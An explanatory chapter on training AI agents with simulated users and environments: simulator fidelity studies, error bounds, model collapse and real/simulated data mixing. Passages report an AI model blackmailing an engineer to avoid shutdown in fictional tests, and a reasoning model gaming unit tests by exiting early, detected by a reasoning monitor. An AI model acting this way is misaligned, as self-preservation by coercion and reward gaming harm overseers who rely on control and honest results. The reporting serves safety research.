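Real records contain few examples of rare cases. If one complaint in 10,000 involves a parcel with someone else's order and the shop gets 1,000 complaints a month, collecting 50 examples will take about 42 years. Dangerous cases are also scarce in the records because people take care to prevent them, and actions nobody has tried are missing altogether.

A simulator can produce all of these on demand. In the theory that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* surveys, a learner that can query a simulator has a coverage factor of 1, the same as one that can explore the real environment freely. But this assumes the simulator is accurate. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) names errors in the learned simulator as the risk of training robots in one.

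A simulator can also fill gaps in the data only with cases that its makers think of or its model generates. The shop's programmers may think of blurred photographs and swapped parcels but not of someone returning a lamp on behalf of a parent who has died. A language model can generate a wider range of customers, but if it mostly produces polite and patient ones, even a million conversations will include few who are rude or impatient.

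### Comparing 24 simulated users with real ones

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures how far simulated users' behaviour differs from real users'. The study used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. A language model inferred each person's goal, and 24 simulators each pursued the same goals in new conversations.

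Another model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. As a check, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

One of the measures, forward KL divergence, is closely related to the coverage ratio. For each cluster, it takes the logarithm of the real share divided by the simulated share, then averages these logarithms over real users. It is high when simulators miss common behaviour. Because it is an average, it can be low even when a few clusters have large gaps.

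The main results use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also counts behaviour that simulators produce too often. A value of 0 means that the two distributions are identical:

| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
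| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Every simulator differed from the real users much more than real users differed from each other. Size alone didn't close the gap, as the two Llama models show. UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing despite its small size, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Some of the gap may also come from the chatbots, since the simulated users talked to a newer model than the real users did.

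When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it rejected proposed solutions and asked for alternatives, as real users do. But it rarely produced terse messages or blunt commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed. An assistant trained with this simulator would get little practice responding to terse messages such as "still broken".

Mixing simulators can help when they have different gaps. If half of real customers are terse, and one simulator is terse 90% of the time and another 10%, drawing equally from the two gives the right proportion. Mehri and colleagues tested this by picking one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Pairing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, and on writing from 0.466 to 0.459. Pairing Gemini with UserLM-8b lowered the writing figure to 0.401, slightly better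 than UserLM-8b alone, but made coding slightly worse. Pairing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, raised the coding figure from Gemma's 0.297 to 0.346.

These gains are small. The best pair on coding was still about eight times as far from the real users as other real users were. Many of the simulators also behave alike, so adding more won't necessarily cover the missing customers.

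### The Berkeley experiment

A gap in behaviour matters for training only if it makes the trained assistant worse. Suh, Raj and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same method and judges, and varied only the simulated user.

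All the main simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest version was given a goal and told to play a human user. A second version took each conversation's opening message from a real user and generated the rest. A third was given a personality, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The last version was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

The assistant could not see the simulated user's goal and had to work it out over up to five exchanges. Two language models that could see the goal then scored the conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward.

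In the main test, the researchers randomly gave each of 283 people one of three writing tasks (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement) and let them choose a topic from a list. Each participant worked with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns, picking the better reply at each turn and continuing the conversation from it. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing user (53.4% to 61.1%).

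After the role-play training, the judges' score for that assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the simulated user it had trained with, but people saw no comparable improvement.

Automated tests covered all four simulated users. WildBench uses 1,024 difficult real conversations, each with a checklist for a good reply. The other test paired the assistants with a new simulated user, which the researchers had fine-tuned on a separate set of real messages:

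| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the new simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.1 |
| Simple role-play | 55.4% | 73.0 |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personalities | 61.3% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 82.8 |

Fine-tuning on real messages probably improved both grounding and coverage, because the simulator's replies then depended on what people had written and included more of their vagueness and impatience. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, but comparing the role-play versions gives a hint. Using real opening messages clearly improved on simple role-play (a 55.2% win rate on WildBench), while the version with invented personalities did about as well as the one with real openings (51.0%, with a margin of 2.8 points).

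A larger model helped only when the simulated user was fine-tuned on real data. Building that user on a 32-billion-parameter model raised the WildBench win rate of the assistant trained with it from 68.4% to 75.0%. Building role-playing users on newer and larger models brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a real user.

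WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because its conversations come from the same source as the training messages. The study with people doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. The 58% win rate may therefore overstate the benefit for other kinds of work. The experiment also used small assistants without tools, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to an agent that must look up orders and pay refunds.

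*MIMESIS* (2026) later extended the result to eight environments. It trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user when tested with each of nine user models that were not used in training. Those nine users were also simulated, so the Berkeley study remains the more direct evidence about people.

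## How simulated data can mislead

If a simulated order system fails to record that a lamp has been refunded, an agent trained in it can learn that a second refund is acceptable. Generating more conversations with the same system doesn't help, because they contain the same error.

### Wrong records behind a correct reply

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can simulate a program that changes stored data. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small coded environments, such as a fund-management system and a one-time password service. For each call, the model received the tool's code and the complete state before the call, and had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. The correct answers came from the program itself, and a prediction counted as correct only if the resulting state matched exactly.

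| Fields changed by the call | Correct states, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Correct states, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 22% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 8.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 4% | 4–28% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of the seven models. The other six all did better on the last group than on the one before it, though one only barely. The last group includes many calls that repeat one simple change, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable. On a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models got 53–81% of states right with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. Letting the models reason first raised the best overall score only from 42.3% to 43.5%.

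Exact matching causes some of the failures. In about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, the correct state contained a value, such as a timestamp, that nobody can know without running the program. Other failures were real errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 received a record showing a task as in progress and predicted that the task was already completed. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations for reasons that appear nowhere in the code, and three of the four treated ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid.

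The agent often can't notice these errors, because it sees the reply but not the stored data. With five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right reply 90% of the time but produced the right state 2% of the time. In the refund example, the simulator might correctly reply that $20 has been refunded but leave the order's refundable balance at $60. The mistake has no effect until the agent or a grader checks the balance, perhaps ten steps later. Simulators that improvise, as Simia does, have a harder task than the one in this test, because they don't receive the complete state.

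Fine-tuning helps a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 6,230 such examples got 45.3% of states right overall, more than any of the seven larger models, but only 2% of those with five changes. A version trained only on calls that change something got slightly more states right, 47.5%, but never wrote the right reply to a call that failed or changed nothing. Liu and colleagues also put their small model into a system that builds training environments, which raised the number of environments that passed its quality check from 191 to 204. They caution that the check resembles the model's training data.

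Letting a program keep the records, as Trace2Env and the coded environments do, is a more dependable remedy. Li and colleagues report in their survey of text-based simulators that restricting the simulator to one kind of output also makes agents' training more stable.

### How errors build up over a run

Suppose a simulator gets each step right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets every step right in about 67% of 20-step conversations (0.98^20) and 36% of 50-step conversations. Getting 90% of 20-step conversations entirely right would require about 99.5% accuracy per step. If the errors are not independent, 98% accuracy per step could leave anywhere from 60% to 98% of 20-step conversations free of errors. The figure is 60% when no conversation has more than one error, and 98% when all the errors fall in the same 2% of conversations.

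One wrong step doesn't always spoil the result, so theorists usually ask how far the simulator can misjudge a policy's value, the total reward that the policy earns on average. The standard answer is the simulation lemma. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Let ε be the largest error in the simulated reward, and δ the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the simulator, then

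|V − V̂| ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1 / (1 − γ) acts as the length of the run. Reward errors grow in proportion to this length, but errors in predicting the next state grow with its square, because one wrong state affects the rewards at every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

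For long runs the formula stops being informative. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and no reward errors, it allows an error of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the usual proof, which lets the simulator misplace fresh probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the real and simulated runs still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t, which leads to

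|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the same example, this gives 66. For small errors the two formulas nearly agree. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit holds in general, by describing a case that reaches this one. In that case, the agent earns 1 at every step forever in the real world, but in the simulator it has a 2% chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no way out.

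The overlap argument also applies to a refund agent that a grader scores once, as a success or failure, after 20 steps. If the simulator misplaces at most 2% of the probability at each step and the grader makes no mistakes, the simulated success rate can differ from the real one by at most 33 percentage points. That is the worst case, and many errors are harmless. For example, the right refund may stay the same even if the simulator gets the customer's street wrong.

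*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, since the formula can't be tightened much further, progress has to come from the objective used to train the simulator. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one such objective. A predicted shop page can match the real page in almost every word and still omit the one product the customer wants. The method therefore rewards the simulator when its predicted page would lead an agent to take the same next action as the real page would.

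A simpler remedy is to start each run from a recorded real situation and simulate only a few steps. At 98% accuracy per step, about 90% of five-step runs contain no error. But a five-step run can't show whether a customer disputes the charge a month later.

The formulas also assume that δ holds in every situation the agent reaches. A simulator is usually most accurate on situations like those in its training data, but as an agent learns, it reaches situations less like them. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case, with one term for the simulator's average error on recorded data and another for the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. Some developers therefore retrain the simulator alongside the agent. According to Li and colleagues, this has worked for web agents, but there is little evidence from other fields.

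### Customers who are too easy to serve

A simulator can apply the shop's rules correctly and still misrepresent its customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports the most direct comparison so far between human and simulated users. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in the 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, was the same throughout.

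With people, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on one of those simulators would expect the agent to fail 22% of the time, but with people it failed 36% of the time.

The conversations suggest why. These are the shares of customers' messages with certain features:

| Feature | People | GPT-4o as customer |
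|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer often opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. People complain when the agent gets something wrong, but simulated customers tend to politely suggest that the agent try something else. The researchers counted these features mostly by matching words and phrases, so the percentages are approximate.

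The models also gave higher ratings than people did. After each conversation, the customer answered a survey with three to five options per question. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. Training an agent on these ratings would do little to make it less robotic. However, GPT-5.1 rated task completion 0.15 points lower than people did.

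The benchmark's automatic reward didn't match human judgments well either. People rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The reward may still be right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the shop's database and may not notice an incorrect refund. However, later audits have also found errors in the benchmark's tasks and rewards.

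Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. For comparison, the best of the 31 models scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

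Making the simulated customer harder to serve isn't a reliable fix either. Agents succeeded much less often with UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages, and Li and colleagues cite this as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, agents also succeeded less often with this model than with human customers, but its similarity score was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. An agent that fails with this model may be failing because the model doesn't behave like a customer.

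The Carnegie Mellon team recommends testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer shouldn't trust the simulated ranking. Developers should also use separate conversations to improve a simulator and to check it. The study is limited because its participants were mostly English-speaking people in the US who played assigned roles, and a paid participant may be more patient than a customer with a broken lamp and $60 at stake.

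These results concern testing, but training with easy simulated customers can also teach an agent bad habits. If every simulated customer supplies the order number at once, the agent never practices asking for it. In the Berkeley experiment, training with a simple role-playing user had no detectable benefit when people used the assistant.

### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate on average can still give a very inaccurate score to the policy that training selects. Training favours policies that score well in the simulator, and a policy can score well either because it is good or because the simulator's errors raise its score.

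Suppose a shop has 100 equally good versions of its refund agent, and a simulator scores each one with a random error. The errors are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The version with the highest score is the one with the largest error, so on average it looks about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 versions, it looks about 3.9 points better.

In practice, some versions really are better than others. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 100 will appear to be about 3.5 points above average but will actually be about 1.8 points above. The truly best version is 2.5 points above average. Choosing by simulator therefore achieves about 70% of the available improvement in this example, but makes the improvement achieved look twice as large as it is.

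The example understates the problem for reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises the score rather than choosing among a fixed set of versions. If the simulator contains one large error that the agent can reach, such as an order that can be refunded repeatedly, training may teach the agent to exploit it.

Lobel and Parr's analysis limits how much a developer can lose by using the policy that looks best in the simulator instead of the truly best one. The loss is at most the sum of the simulator's errors about those two policies, which in the worst case is twice the limit for a single policy. A developer can reduce the loss by making the simulator more accurate about these two policies, even if it stays wrong about thousands of poor ones, but nobody knows in advance which two they are.

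In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a reasoning model being trained to write code that passed unit tests. The model learned to make the program exit early with a success code, before all the tests had run, which earned the reward without solving the task. The researchers discovered this by having another model read its reasoning. The fault was in the environment, which treated an early exit as a pass, rather than in the tests, so more training in that environment would not have corrected the habit.

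Fixing loopholes one at a time works for the ones people notice. Another remedy is to average the scores from several simulators. If four simulators make independent errors of the same size, averaging halves the standard deviation of the error, and the exaggeration in the top score among 100 equally good versions falls from 2.5 points to 1.25. But language models often make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

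The shop should also test the winner again on real customers. The new result has its own random error, but the shop didn't choose the agent because of that error, so the result is right on average. This protection weakens if the shop keeps testing new versions on the same customers' cases and picking the best.

### Correct examples, narrow lessons

Simulated examples can also be correct and still teach too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a set of fictional tests, a model works as an agent with a strong goal and gets a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests.

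Anthropic first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not take that option and fine-tuned the model on them, but the rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated responses with instructions to consider ethics openly, and removed the instructions before training. These responses made equally harmless choices but also explained them. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and almost tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

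A quite different dataset did as well on the test as the near-copies of it, with one twenty-eighth of the text. In this dataset, the person faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, while training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

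Kutasov and colleagues consider that kind of training risky because it makes the test look solved while most of the underlying problem remains. A shop would make the same mistake if it tested its agent on cracked lamps, found errors and then trained it on thousands of simulated cracked lamps. The agent's test score would rise even if it still couldn't handle a cracked mirror.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a different situation, because the advice was also better written. Claude had reviewed and rewritten each answer using Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so using a different situation might have achieved much less on its own.

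Some separate evidence suggests that variety in training data helps. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and the researchers now think this largely explains why the model behaved badly as an agent. When they added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of these chats, the model improved somewhat faster on the tests of agents' behaviour, even though the chats never required the tools.

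A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from an example. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about the values the models were meant to have, then fine-tuned them on behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Kutasov's team likewise combined documents about the constitution with fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and the rate of blackmail in one experiment fell from 65% to 19%. Language models wrote those documents and stories too, so simulated data helped correct a problem it had contributed to.

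### Watson for Oncology

IBM sold hospitals a system called Watson for Oncology that recommended cancer treatments. In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". A senior IBM health officer had presented the slides the previous summer, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, which reproduces the opening of STAT's report. The slides attributed the errors largely to how IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained the system, using a small number of "synthetic" cases.

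IBM disputed this account. In Fortune, Morris (2018) quotes the company as calling it "not an accurate or timely representation", and notes that no patients were harmed. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports that IBM says the recommendations, which covered 13 cancers, were based on data from real patients. The two sides therefore disagree about what the training data was and how well the system worked.

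If the slides were right, the system had at least two problems. A small set of invented patients can't include many of the combinations of illnesses and earlier treatments that doctors see. The treatment recommendations also came from only a few specialists, which the documents criticised, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Using real patient records with the same specialists' advice would have fixed only the first problem.

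The case is weak evidence about synthetic data in general, though it is often used as a warning against it. It rests on a company's internal diagnosis, which the company publicly disputed, and nobody published a comparison with the same system trained on real cases.

### Training on a model's own output

Another danger is training each new model on data generated by the previous one. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models trained this way got worse with each generation, first losing rare content and eventually producing nonsense, a process they called model collapse.

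Rare cases can disappear from simulated data by chance alone. Suppose a shop trains a customer simulator on 1,000 complaints, one of which is about a parcel containing someone else's order. Even if the simulator matches the frequencies in its training data exactly, a new set of 1,000 simulated complaints has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including no such complaint. If the shop trains each new simulator only on the previous one's output, a case that disappears never returns, and the chance that this one has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%.

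Variety shrinks in the same way. If each generation fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the one before, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, 37% of it is left (0.99^100). Real models also make systematic errors, which the next generation copies and adds to.

The result depends heavily on discarding the old data. When Shumailov's team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in the same year that developers normally add new data to what they already have. For linear regression, they proved that if each new dataset replaces the last, estimation error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large in the tenth generation as in the first. If the datasets accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about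 1.64) times its first-generation level.

Error stays bounded when each generation's data is added to the earlier data, because each new dataset makes up a smaller part of the whole. In the tenth generation, the newest data is a tenth of the total, so its random errors have a tenth of the influence and contribute a hundredth as much to the squared error as the first generation's did. These contributions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser's team found the same pattern in experiments with language models and image generators.

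Collapse is therefore not inevitable for developers who keep their real data, but the synthetic data they add may not improve the model. In later theoretical work, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed for regression models that even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also call this collapse, although the model stops improving rather than getting worse. This result is compatible with the earlier one because a model's error can stay within a limit without ever falling to zero.

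In both results, synthetic data is an imperfect copy of real data. An outside check can improve it by adding information that the model didn't have. If a program tests a thousand simulated refund conversations against the returns policy and discards those that break it, the remaining ones can be better than the model's usual output. The check has to depend on something other than the model, or it will repeat the model's misreadings. It also can't restore missing cases. If the simulator no longer produces conversations about parcels containing someone else's order, the shop has to get them from its real records.

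## How much weight to give simulated data

Suppose the shop has 100 conversations with real customers and 10,000 simulated ones. If it trains its agent on all of them equally, 99% of the data is simulated and the agent picks up the simulator's mistakes. If it discards the simulated ones, the agent has only 100 examples to learn from. The shop can choose a point in between by setting a mixing weight, α, which is the share of the training objective given to simulated data. It ranges from 0 (only real data) to 1 (only simulated data).

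### The best weight in a simple problem

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) works out the best α for estimating averages. Suppose customers rate ten aspects of the shop's service, such as speed and politeness, and the shop wants to estimate the d = 10 average ratings from n real survey responses and m simulated ones. Each rating has a variance of 1. The simulator's average for each aspect is wrong by a fixed amount, and b² is the sum of the squares of these ten amounts. The error of an estimate is the expected sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true averages.

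With real responses alone, the error is d/n, because averaging n responses divides the variance by n. If the shop pools all the responses, the error is

(m / (n + m))² × b² + d / (n + m)

The first term comes from the simulator's bias and the second from chance. Adding more simulated responses shrinks the second term but pushes the first towards b², so with enough simulated responses the shop does no better than if it had no real data.

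The shop can instead average the two sets separately and combine the results, giving the simulated average a weight of α and the real one a weight of 1 − α. The error is then

α²b² + α²d/m + (1 − α)²d/n

Raising α increases the first two terms and reduces the third. The error is lowest where these changes balance, at α(b² + d/m) = (1 − α)d/n. Solving for α gives

α* = (d/n) / (b² + d/m + d/n)

and the error at that weight is

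(d/n) × (b² + d/m) / (b² + d/m + d/n)

Since b² + d/m is the error of the simulated data alone, the formula weights each source in inverse proportion to its error. If both sources are equally accurate, each gets half the weight.

When n = 100, m = 10,000 and b² = 0.2, the simulated averages are off by about 0.14 standard deviations on each aspect, and the real averages are off by about 0.10 because of chance.

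| Method | α | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data alone | 0 | 0.100 |
| Simulated data alone | 1 | 0.201 |
| Pooling | 0.99 | 0.197 |
| Best weighting | 0.33 | 0.067 |

Pooling the real and simulated data nearly doubles the error the shop would get from real data alone, while the best weighting cuts that error by a third, to 0.067. The shop would need 150 real responses to match this without simulated data, so the 10,000 simulated responses help about as much as 50 more real ones.

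In general, m simulated responses are worth d / (b² + d/m) real ones. The shop's first 100 are worth 33, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 50. Halving b² would double that limit to 100, so after the first few hundred responses the shop gains more from improving the simulator than from running the old one for longer.

The best weight also falls as real data accumulates. With 1,000 real responses, α* is about 0.05. The simulated data is still worth 50 real responses, but it reduces the error by only 5%.

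### Choosing the weight on real data

The shop doesn't know b², because it doesn't know the true averages. In this problem it can estimate b² roughly from the distance between its two sets of averages, whose expected square is the denominator of the formula for α*. No such shortcut exists for neural networks. Jain and colleagues recommend training with several values of α and keeping the one that gives the lowest error on real data held out from training. For one type of regression, they prove that this finds a nearly optimal weight when the datasets are large.

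The held-out data has to come from real customers. If the shop tested its estimates on simulated responses, it would be measuring how far the estimates are from the simulator's averages. The best α would then appear to be 0.997, and using it would give an error of 0.20 on real customers, twice the error from ignoring the simulator.

But α doesn't have to be exact. In the example, any α below 0.66 (twice the best value) beats real data alone, and α = 0.5 gives an error of 0.075.

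Jain and colleagues also propose a way to avoid training a model for every α. The developer trains some models on real data alone and others on simulated data alone, measures how each kind's error falls as its dataset grows, and uses the two curves to predict the error of a model trained on any mixture. The predictions were close in most of their tests, which included film reviews, photographs and cancer patients' survival. In the tests on actual records, though, the substitute was another real dataset, such as reviews from a different website, so those tests give little evidence about simulators.

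Even a very inaccurate simulator helps slightly at the best α. With b² = 10, the best weight is 0.01 and the error falls from 0.100 to 0.099. This is a form of Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that pulling estimates of three or more averages towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces their expected total error. A gain of 1% is too small to matter in practice, and an imprecise choice of α could easily cancel it.

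*The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) shows, as expected, that adding simulated images can make models better at counting branches in photographs of plants, but adding too many makes them worse. With real images alone, the average error was 1.069 branches. It fell to a low of 0.988 with seven simulated images for each real one (α = 0.875), and changed little up to 18 (α = 0.95). Beyond 22 (α = 0.96), the models did worse than with real images alone. Choosing better images to simulate helped more than adjusting the ratio. The error fell to 0.912 when the simulated plants' branch counts followed a smoothed version of the real distribution.

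*Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives the same U-shaped curve for a broader class of learning problems. In these problems, the best share depends on the distance between the real and simulated distributions, much as α* depends on b².

### What the formula leaves out

In the survey problem, every response measures the same ten averages, so simulated responses can reduce noise but can't cover anything new. Simulated conversations, however, can include cases missing from the real ones, such as a parcel containing someone else's order.

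The bias in the formula is also fixed, but the effective bias may grow during training because an agent that learns by trial and error can come to exploit the simulator's errors.

Finally, the shop has to use one set of averages for both sources, whereas a neural network can learn to respond differently to each. For example, it might predict that a customer will give an order number only when the customer is simulated. This seems to matter a lot in robotics, where researchers have varied α most directly.

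### Robots trained on real and simulated demonstrations

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained robots to imitate demonstrations. At each step, the training program picked a simulated example with probability α and a real one otherwise. They used 50 real demonstrations for each of three tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen, and 20 for each of three tasks with a humanoid at a table.

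For every task, the researchers also built a "digital cousin", a simulated scene with the same goal and the same kinds of objects, but not exact copies of them. People demonstrated the tasks in these scenes, and software adapted their demonstrations to new object positions, producing 10,000 simulated demonstrations of each arm task and 1,000 of each humanoid task.

With real data alone, the robots succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding the digital cousins raised this to about 81%. When older simulated data not designed for these tasks was added instead, the average was 73.5% by the results for the six tasks, though the paper reports 76.8%. Using all three sources gave 83.2%. Part of these gains came from one easy task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the digital cousins added 25 points instead of 36.

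The benefit was often large in situations that the real data didn't cover. In one test, the researchers removed all real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the workspace, then tested the robots there. The digital cousins raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated runs to 100 real demonstrations raised a robot's success rate from 52% to 86%, and the gains were again largest in conditions missing from the real data. Grounding the simulated world in the real one added 18 percentage points on average, and grounding the robot's simulated behaviour added 10.

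Maddukuri and colleagues varied α on one humanoid task, moving a cup from a plate to the table, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. Success peaked at 95% with α = 0.99, rather than at an even split, then fell to 60% as α rose towards 0.999. Training on real data alone gave 65%.

The survey formula doesn't explain this result well. Real data alone and almost purely simulated data gave similar success rates, so the formula would give each about half the weight. But the robot did best with 99% simulated data, and it still needed the remaining 1% of real data.

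Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMIND 2.0*, also found that robots benefited from a large share of simulated data. They compared training on one simulated run per real run (α = 0.5) with training on five (α = 0.83). On the two hardest tasks, the larger share raised the success rate of the model XR-1 from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.5 to 0.7, and that of Diffusion Policy from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.3 to 0.5. A third model, ACT, failed both tasks at every ratio. Because the higher share came from adding simulated runs, the total number of runs also rose, so the gains may not come from the share alone. If each rate comes from ten attempts, as in the paper's main tests, each gain is only one or two more successes.

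### How a policy can learn from mostly simulated data

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, offer an explanation. They studied diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action. They show that the ideal policy for a given set of training data combines the actions from both sources, and that the influence of the real examples is

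(1 − α)p_real / ((1 − α)p_real + αp_sim)

Here p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current situation and the partly formed action match the real and simulated examples, respectively. The policy's internal representation determines which situations count as similar.

With α = 0.99, the real examples have only 1% of the influence if the situation matches both sources equally well, but 50% if it matches the real examples 99 times as closely. A policy that recognises real camera images can therefore rely on real examples where it has them, even though they make up a tiny share of its training.

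A policy does best when it represents real and simulated situations as similar enough to transfer skills but can still distinguish them. If it represents them as completely different, it learns nothing useful from the simulation. If it can't tell them apart, it may use an action it learned in simulation where the real world requires a different one.

Lei and colleagues first tested this on a small artificial problem with about 30 real and 3,000 simulated examples, where they could set the similarity directly. Similarity explained about half of the variation in error, and α explained about a fifth. When the two sources were completely separate or completely overlapping, changing α made almost no difference.

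They then trained robots to assemble a nut, put away a mug and hang one up, with 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones per task. In some experiments a second simulator stood in for the real world, so that they could control how it differed from the first. In these, the best results came with α between 0.70 and 0.98. (The paper reports the real share, w, so α = 1 − w.)

In most settings, policies that represented the two sources more similarly succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. When Lei and colleagues trained policies to keep the sources apart, the average success rate fell from 52% to 47%. Yet a small classifier could identify an example's source almost without error from a normal policy's internal representation.

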